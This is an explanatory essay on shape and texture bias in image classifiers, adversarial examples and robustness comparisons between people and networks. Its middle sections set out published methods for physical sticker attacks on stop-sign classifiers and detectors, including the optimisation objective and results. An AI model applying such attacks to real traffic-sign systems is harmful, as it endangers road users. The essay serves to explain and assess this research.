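Researchers used to explain convolutional networks by saying that the early layers find edges, the middle layers assemble them into parts such as wheels, and the late layers recognise whole objects by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, each given one of 1,000 labels.

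The experimenters started with 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or, for manufactured things, many bottles side by side. They then used a style transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture could belong to different categories. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them there was no right answer.

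If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape in a picture, counting only answers that match either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, the design most later work uses, labelled a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin an Indian elephant.

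The likely reason is that texture is nearly enough to predict the label on ImageNet, as red was in the toy example. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show any large shape. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When both networks were trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the patch network's top-five accuracy was 10.0% and the ordinary ResNet-50's was 79.0%. Training on these pictures also raised the ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

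This is the most useful result in the paper because it shows that the same network design, trained on the same task of predicting labels, could learn shape once texture no longer helped with that task. Accuracy on normal photographs at first fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets and finishing on the normal one brought it back up to 76.7%.

### Was it texture?

One problem with the images is that style transfer spread texture over the background as well as the object, which greatly increased the amount of texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as researchers gradually restored a whitened background. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the "textures" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that the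 icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their larger objection is that a conflict between cues shows which one a network follows, but not how much it needs either when the two agree. So they damaged one kind of feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A coarse grid breaks up the overall outline, and a fine one breaks up the parts too. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives each observer's accuracy as a share of their score on the undamaged pictures.

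| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks mainly rely on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

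The title overstates the results in the table. When texture was smoothed away, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network still depended on texture much more than people did. Some of the network's loss may have come from never having seen smoothed pictures. It is also surprising how little people needed the overall outline to recognise these photographs. They did nearly as well when the pictures were cut into nine squares and shuffled.

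Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may just do more damage than smoothing. To compare like with like, they measured how well a fixed set of simple image statistics still separated the 16 categories. If $J$ is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

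$$1-\frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Researchers compared the effects of blurring a picture and warping it. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the networks relied more on texture.

But Jiang and colleagues had also replaced both operations. At one typical setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept only 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, so the new operations probably explain a good part of the reversal. Blur also softens outlines, which is why Burgert and colleagues had preferred a filter that keeps edges. The measure also depends on which simple statistics one picks. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks and data they tested.

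*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people agreed poorly when asked to name the textures in the original images, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's replacement test shows shapes and textures separately, in 6,000 cleaner pictures, and scores a network by how high it ranks the right label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, which is practically neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old one. However, people know half of the new test's categories by shape and the other half by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The test measures how well a network can use each cue, and a network that uses both equally well might still follow texture when the two conflict.

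The papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. ResNet-50 uses shape a good deal in ordinary photographs, but in the old images, where shape and texture conflict, it usually relies on texture. The conflict result may be more relevant to a defaced sign, because an attacker's sticker can add evidence for a wrong label while most of the sign stays visible.

### Networks that follow shape

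Some later networks show a much stronger shape bias on the original conflict images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a very large vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. But size and design alone don't determine shape bias. A transformer version of CLIP reached at most 46.4% in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), and *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports roughly 53% to 74% for models that answer questions about pictures. The training objective also matters. Networks that also learn to model the images themselves lean more towards shape, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). Standard networks still mostly followed texture on a small conflict set in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*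 (2026).

Shape bias is a ratio, so these percentages don't show how accurate a network is. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. *FlexiViT* (2022) found that transformers with larger patches had more shape bias mainly because they were worse at recognising texture.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) changed only how the training pictures looked over the course of training. The pictures began blurred, faint and nearly colourless, as a newborn would see them, and gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour in line with measurements of human sight up to the age of 25. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%. That version lost some accuracy, but a milder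 one reached a shape bias of 70% and raised standard accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. The gradual gain in contrast contributed most to the increase in shape bias, which reached 73% with contrast alone and 41% with sharpness alone.

A network trained on labels can learn features that people don't use, including some that people can't see, but it doesn't have to. The same design has scored 22%, 81% and 90%, depending on the pictures. These experiments support the first claim in Comiter's argument if it means that people and networks often learn different things, but not if it means that any network trained on labels must learn something inhuman.

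A high shape bias also falls far short of a concept. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes arranged to form a hidden shape that people spot easily. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which had an 81% shape bias, found 14.3% of the shapes. The network with the infant-like training found 36.2%, more than GPT-4o (15.2%) or Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), though newer general models may do better. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that vision-language models recognise the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people are nearly perfect at both.

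## How can a few stickers turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign?

Training uses calculus to adjust a network's weights until the network labels a picture correctly. An attacker can use the same calculus to adjust the picture instead, keeping the weights fixed, until the network labels it incorrectly. The change needed is often surprisingly small, and the arithmetic of a weighted sum largely explains why.

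### The arithmetic of small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a classifier with no layers, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that it receives the 3,072 numbers of a 32-by-32 colour picture, and that its score $s$ is the lead of "stop" over "speed limit":

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i+b$$

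An attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$. The most harmful choice lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score down together, by a total of

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If $m$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3.1. A change of 0.01 is two or three steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Yet it turns a lead of 2, at which "stop" has a probability of 88%, into a deficit of about 1.1, at which "speed limit" has roughly 75%.

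A sticker changes fewer inputs, but changes each one much more. If it covers 5% of the inputs, about 154, and moves each by 0.5, the score falls by about 7.7. This overturns even a lead of 5, changing the classifier's output from a 99.3% probability of "stop" to a 94% probability of "speed limit".

How far the score shifts depends heavily on the direction of the changes. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.06 instead of 3.1 (assuming every weight is 0.1 in size). A sticker with random speckles typically shifts it by about 0.6 instead of 7.7. This helps explain the gap between average-case and worst-case performance.

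The figure of 7.7 slightly overstates what the attacker can do. An input already at 0.9 cannot rise by 0.5, and a plain black or white patch moves neighbouring inputs in the same direction even if their weights have opposite signs. On the other hand, the attacker can put the sticker where the weights are largest.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It normally misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When they changed the value of each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits readable, it misclassified 99%.

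A real network isn't a weighted sum, but they argued that it behaves much like one in the neighbourhood of any given picture. They therefore used the chain rule to find how the loss $L$ changes with each pixel, and moved every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This single-step method is called the *fast gradient sign method*. It made one convolutional network mislabel 87% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this because altered pictures lay across many separate linear pieces of a network. There are also several rival explanations.

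Researchers had discovered the phenomenon about a year earlier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate tiny changes to a picture. For every picture they tried, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a label of their choice, and each time they found one that was hard to see. They got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*, a name still in use.

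When researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different examples, though the rate varied a lot. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, while digits altered to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time.

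Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", which is more or less the argument Comiter made five years later. But their calculation supports only the paper's other explanation, that the weakness comes from adding up many inputs. Any score that adds up thousands of inputs with weights of this size has the weakness, whether or not the weights pick out something sensible.

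### Making it work on a real sign

Someone standing at a junction can't shift every pixel in a car's camera by 0.01. They can alter the sign but not the trees behind it. The camera will see the sign from many distances and angles, it won't register very faint changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour that a computer might ask for. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these constraints into the search for a perturbation. They looked for the change $\delta$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

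$$\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The last term measures how far the stickers are from fooling the network across many views of the sign. Each $x_i$ is one view, either a real photograph taken from some position or a photograph that has been digitally cropped, brightened or warped. $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in that view. $J$ is a loss like the one used in training, except that the target label $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants instead of the correct one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over views, so a pattern that works only from straight ahead has a high average loss.

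The mask $M$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else, which confines the change to a few patches. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The non-printability score, NPS, penalises colours far from any the printer can produce.

To decide where to put the patches, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign and looked at where the changes concentrated. They then shaped the mask like graffiti, reasoning that people see graffiti so often that they would ignore it.

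The researchers trained two classifiers as targets for their attack. The US network used the 17 most common of the 47 sign types in LISA, a collection of American road signs, because most of the others were rare. This small network had three convolutional layers and got 91% of test signs right. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) put the network's training set at only about 4,500 signs. The German network used a well-known German collection, but the researchers replaced its stop signs with American ones because they had no German sign to put stickers on. It got 95.7% of test signs right, and 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 photographs of stop signs.

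These networks were nearly perfect on clean stop signs, but the US network misclassified about one in eleven signs in its test set, even without an attack.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as a success only if the network labelled the clean sign correctly from the same position and gave the altered sign the label they had chosen in advance. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and had the network classify every tenth frame. The US network labelled the clean stop sign correctly in all these tests.

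| Change to the stop sign | Network | Lab views with the chosen wrong label | Drive-by frames with the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, like a faded stop sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white camouflage stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | US | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white camouflage stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The attackers chose "Speed Limit 45" as the target label for the US network and "Speed Limit 80" for the German one. Comiter cites this experiment for his taped sign, so his green light seems to be a mistake. His attacker also needs only tape and walking shoes, while the real attackers needed access to the network, a set of photographs and an optimisation program before they could cut out the stickers.

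With the camouflage stickers, the US network's probability for "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%. The lowest came from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, where "stop" got 31%. The German network gave the wrong speed limit much higher probabilities, often 95% or more. It failed to return the chosen label three times, but in two of those cases it correctly returned "stop".

The graffiti-like stickers failed to produce a speed limit label in five views, four of them from 5 feet away, and worked in every view from 15 feet or more. In one of those five views, the network returned "yield", which is also wrong. The success rate is 73.3% if any wrong label counts, the figure IEEE Spectrum quoted from an earlier version of the paper.

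Eykholt and colleagues compared a sign bearing their stickers with a clean sign. It would have been useful to also test a sign with the same area covered by arbitrary stickers, since covering part of any sign may confuse a small network. But coverage alone can't be the main explanation, because a network with 17 labels would be very unlikely to return the label the attackers had chosen beforehand in all 15 views if the pattern on the stickers didn't matter.

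The method also worked on a larger network trained on everyday objects. One sticker made the network label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten views. Another was meant to make it label a coffee mug as a cash machine. This worked in 10 of 14 views, and in the other four the network also failed to label the object as a mug.

Eykholt and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, which assume that the attacker has access to the network's internals. They defended this assumption by arguing that someone who owned a car could probably reconstruct a close approximation of its network. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, so that it matched the pictures used in the search. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the camouflage stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US network and 60% on the German one. The networks still gave some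 wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so careful cropping mattered more for producing the chosen label than for causing an error.

### The dispute over detectors

A car's camera doesn't deliver neatly cropped signs. Its software needs a *detector*, a program that searches a whole scene for objects, draws a box around each one and labels the boxes. A group at the University of Illinois thought that this would defeat the attack. (The first author, Jiajun Lu, is not the Lu of the infant-vision experiment.)

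In their first paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested patterns made with existing methods, which didn't average over views. They printed stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, a popular detector called YOLO found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by one repeated-step method. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The group asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

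In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the Illinois group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the clean ones, even though the patterns had worked from 15 positions in the sticker experiment.

Lu and colleagues argued that nobody needs a program that classifies closely cropped road signs, except as part of a detector. Cropping a sign to its edges and shrinking it to 32 by 32 pixels also removes much of the variation in distance and angle that the stickers were meant to work across. They added that a detector places its boxes only roughly, so the pattern lands in a different part of the box each time, and that the detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

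Lu and colleagues were right that a classifier given cropped images is a poor stand-in for what a car uses. But Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers against one small classifier, so trying them on YOLO was a transfer attack on a very different program. Its failure is only weak evidence about stickers computed against YOLO itself. Lu and colleagues were careful to claim only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector.

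This stopped being true within about two months, when the Illinois group published such an attack itself in December 2017. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) created patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign" across frames from several videos. Some of the patterns also fooled YOLO. But they had to cover the whole sign and change it drastically. Of three that worked digitally, only the most extreme worked at all reliably once printed, and its success depended on the background and the brightness of the print. Changes confined to a small region, as a sticker's would be, succeeded only occasionally.

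The same month, Eykholt and colleagues reported that they had managed it with stickers, in a short *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The full account is in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The researchers attacked YOLO v2, which divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to push the probability of "stop sign" below the detector's threshold in every box. So the researchers replaced the wrong-label term in their formula with the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box, and searched for stickers that made it as low as possible. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their early patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position in the picture.

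They then filmed a real stop sign while approaching it from 30 feet. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. All the patterns were computed against YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN row shows a transfer attack.

| Detector | Two stickers, indoors | Two stickers, outdoors | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% | 85.6% | 72.5% |
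| Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% | 85.9% | 40.2% |

This result counters the claim that detectors can't be fooled, but it is weaker than the result for classifiers and somewhat different. The detector missed the stop sign rather than labeling it a speed limit sign, and Eykholt and colleagues left changing a detected sign's label to future work. They also don't give a comparable count for a clean sign, which matters because detectors miss some of those too.

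Eykholt and colleagues expect a real system to decide by the majority of frames. Under that rule, the stickers would fool YOLO v2 outdoors but clearly fail against Faster R-CNN, which they weren't designed to fool. Detections can also come too late for a car to stop. In the early tests, described in plain language in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), both detectors found the sign only once the camera was 3 to 4 feet away. All of these tests examined the detector alone, with no car acting on its output, but researchers have since tested commercial cars.

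The group also designed a sticker to make YOLO v2 detect a stop sign where there was none. With several copies on an office wall and a cupboard, the program detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. A person would see some odd stickers. It is hard to say a program that makes this mistake has the concept of a stop sign, at least in the sense of knowing what one is for and where it belongs.

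But in poor light, at sharp angles or from far away, the camera could no longer register the details of the stickers on the real sign. It clearly captured only the sign's outline, general colour and lettering, and the attack stopped working. Eykholt and colleagues suspect that an attacker would then have to change these large features, for example by fixing attachments to the edges of the sign so that it no longer looked octagonal.

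## How do people and networks compare on damaged images?

Attacks like these are poor evidence of how networks cope with ordinary graffiti, which is all Comiter's driver has to face. To compare people and networks fairly, researchers have shown both the same distorted pictures. If recognising a thing under unfamiliar damage requires having the concept of it, people should do much better than networks.

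For some years, people recognized damaged images better than networks did. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three standard networks on photographs with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, low contrast and rotation, and people did far better. By 2021, when the group tested newer networks, the gap had nearly closed. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, attributed this mainly to larger training sets. The fragile networks had learned from the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, and most of the robust ones from between 14 million and 3.6 billion. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report that people average 72% on the 17 tests from 2021, while two large later networks get 78% and 80%.

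However, the billions of web pictures used for training include many that are blurred, grainy or badly compressed. The networks may have learned to cope with unfamiliar damage, or they may have seen similar damage before.

### Six kinds of damage meant to be new

To tell these apart, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented distortions so artificial that even a web-sized training set should hardly contain them. (LAION is a huge public collection of captioned web images.) They applied six distortions, at five strengths each, to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which made 131,040 pictures. The photographs came from 16 classes, such as dog, boat, bottle and tool.

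*Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour. *Vertical lines* redraws the picture in short bent strokes. *Glitched* shifts strips of the picture sideways and misaligns the colours. *Luminance checkerboard* lightens and darkens alternate squares. *Geometric shapes* covers the object with circles, squares and stars, and *stickers* covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

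Nineteen students did the task in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures, for 11,400 trials in all. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on the same task. They also tested two general multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000 pictures. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

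| Observer | Glitched | Vertical lines | Mosaic | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.0% | 43.6% | 50.8% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 53.1% | 47.0% |
| Best person | 78.7% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 35.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| EVA-G (large transformer) | 70.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 81.0% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L (large transformer) | 78.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
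| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 45.4% | 42.8% | 36.5% | 54.2% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 38.1% | 60.9% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 18.8% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 19.9% |

The "best person" seems to be a composite of several students. Each student apparently worked on only two of the distortions, so about six people attempted each one, and the top scores in different columns may come from different people.

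People and the best networks are roughly level on the first three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best networks are far ahead on the other three. The sticker result is the hardest to reconcile with Comiter's argument. The patches hide about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest, yet EVA-G named 53.4% of these objects correctly on average, compared with 35.7% for the best person. ResNet-50, the design used in much of the evidence on texture, scored close to chance. Tests of only that generation of networks would have shown the gap expected from the stop sign argument.

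It is less clear whether EVA-G did this by recognising objects. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks used bits of background visible between the stickers, which would be a familiar shortcut. They also suggest that masked training helps. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, so covered objects resemble what they saw in training. When GPT-4o got a sticker picture wrong, the images on the stickers had typically misled it, and it missed the larger picture underneath.

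To check whether the strongest settings destroy the object, Li and colleagues trained a large CLIP-based network further on 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures, and it lost only 0.6 points on clean photographs. So most of the pictures hold enough information to identify the class, though not necessarily information that a person would use. People might also improve with practice, but they were not given this much training.

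(For stickers and shapes, the paper gives two conflicting sets of accuracies before the extra training, so the size of those gains is uncertain. The main result doesn't depend on this. Even if somebody had swapped the two columns for the networks, EVA-G would beat the best person on both.)

### How fair was the contest?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think their distortions were new to the networks. They could easily find web images resembling the older distortions. Networks that did well on the older tests did much worse on the new one. And the statistics of the new pictures, measured with a CLIP network's features, were further from those of LAION's images (a distance of about 70, compared with about 40 for the older test set).

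The second reason is weak, since a test can be hard without being new. The other reasons show that the new pictures are less like those on the web than the old ones were, but not that the web has none like them. Glitch art and photo mosaics are both established genres online, and the glitch program is based on a public tool. Still, pictures of a dog with hundreds of little photographs scattered over them can't be common. So the best networks seem to have handled damage that was at least unusual for them.

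The specialised networks in the table had trained on ImageNet's training photographs, and the test images were damaged photographs from the same collection. The networks could therefore have learned which backgrounds usually accompany which objects in ImageNet. The students had two practice blocks of 45 pictures.

Forcing a choice among 16 classes also helps whoever guesses better. Someone who sees blue between the stickers can pick "boat" or "fish" with fair odds without recognising anything. A driver, by contrast, doesn't know in advance that the thing ahead belongs to one of 16 kinds, and can slow down if they can't tell what it is.

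Viewing time matters more for the older experiments, which showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds and followed it with a burst of noise that limits further processing. The 2.5 seconds in the newer experiment allow several looks, though people might do better with a minute and a stronger incentive. The students earned a bonus for any block in which they got more than 90% right, but average accuracies were between 29% and 71%, so the bonus was probably rarely achievable.

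These objections might well shrink the networks' lead, but the lead would have to shrink a great deal to restore the old view that people were far ahead on any damage a network hadn't trained on.

### Do they fail on the same images?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues proposed *error consistency* to measure this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two observers' accuracies, and let $p_o$ be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree in this sense on a share $p_e$ of the images. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be:

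$$p_e=ab+(1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose that two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. If their mistakes were independent, their expected agreement would be $p_e = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, and they would both be wrong on about 4 images. If they are actually both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, then $p_o$ is 0.80 and $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. A $\kappa$ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 would mean that they agree only as often as their accuracies predict.

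On the six new distortions, Li and colleagues found values up to roughly 0.4 between networks and people, about the same range as older networks had on older tests. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That may be right, but two things make the number hard to interpret. Only one person saw each picture, so nobody knows how consistent two people would be on this test. A network can also score lower for being more accurate than people, and one that made no mistakes would score 0. Suppose a person gets 72% right, a network gets 95% right, and the person also misses every picture the network misses. They agree on 77% of the images, but chance would give 69.8%, so $\kappa$ is only 0.24.

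Wolff and colleagues examined this trade-off on the 2021 tests, where consistency between two people averages 0.43. A large CLIP model scored 0.28 and an even larger transformer scored 0.26. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to the CLIP model, its consistency with people rose to 0.37, its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average.

Their explanation is that a person can't take in fine detail during a 200-millisecond flash, while a network receives every pixel. The blur that worked best roughly matches the detail that human vision passes on in that time. If so, a good part of the difference in errors comes from the input and has little to do with what either has learned about dogs or boats. For distortions, the experiment also goes against Comiter's causal claim, because making the network fail more like people made it less accurate.

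Blurring doesn't remove the difference, since 0.37 is still below 0.43 and part of the gain may come simply from matching human accuracy. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the older human data after grouping 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much they lowered human accuracy. They excluded the most extreme group, where people were guessing, because there is no point in comparing guesses. In the remaining groups, one person's failures predicted another person's better than they predicted almost any network's.

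Which networks made the most human-like errors depended on how badly the images were damaged. Under mild damage, the errors of convolutional networks were more like people's than those of vision transformers were. Under severe damage the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero for heavy blur and noise. Vision-language models did comparatively well at both levels. The human figures are imprecise because there were only four people per condition, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any single score for how human-like a network is.

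Error consistency doesn't measure which wrong answer an observer gives. Xu and colleagues therefore also counted how often two observers chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. Under mild damage, several networks came close to the human level on this measure. Some distortions apparently lead people and networks to the same wrong answers.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) looked at the direction of mistakes in about 83,000 human trials from the 2018 experiments. If an observer calls 30% of noisy bears "dog" but only 5% of noisy dogs "bear", the pair has an asymmetry of 0.25. People showed some asymmetry in 71% of class pairs, but it averaged only 0.04. Networks showed it in 54% of pairs, with an average of 0.14. People's mistakes were spread thinly over many pairs, while a network that was doing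 badly tended to give many pictures the same few labels.

The count of pairs includes even tiny differences, so a few careless clicks would inflate the human figure. But multiplying the two numbers gives a rough average over all pairs of 0.03 for people and 0.075 for networks, so the networks' mistakes were still more lopsided. This was true of three standard networks even though their accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's. Training on noisy pictures made the networks more accurate than people and their mistakes less lopsided, but the mistakes still weren't spread the way people's were.

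These results support the first claim in the stop sign argument, that people and networks learn different things, though less strongly than the raw consistency scores suggest. They offer little support for the second claim, because the networks that differ from people often do better on random damage.

### Vision-language models in 2026

General models that answer questions about pictures handle some kinds of damage much worse than others. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 133 damage settings. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the nine models in the main comparison got between 85% and 91% right with clean images. Most mild damage lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less. But mild "glass blur", which jumbles neighbouring pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Turning the picture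 upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at full strength.

The worst settings, which resampled or warped the picture, lowered scores by 26 to 34 points. These drops understate the damage, because the models could answer many of the questions without any picture. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% with clean pictures and 40.0% with none, so its worst drop of 33.9 points removed 70% of the benefit of seeing the picture. The drops are relative to each model's own score and don't compare models with people, who also find some things harder to recognize upside down. Even so, how bad a picture looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to how much it will lower a model's score.

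The viewer in the Bayesian example recognised the stop sign partly by knowing that the white patches were stickers. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested a related ability, identifying the damage itself. Each of its 13,500 questions showed a damaged picture and offered four combinations of a distortion and its strength, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". The best of 18 models, the open Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 51.6%. Three people with imaging experience averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 questions, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time.

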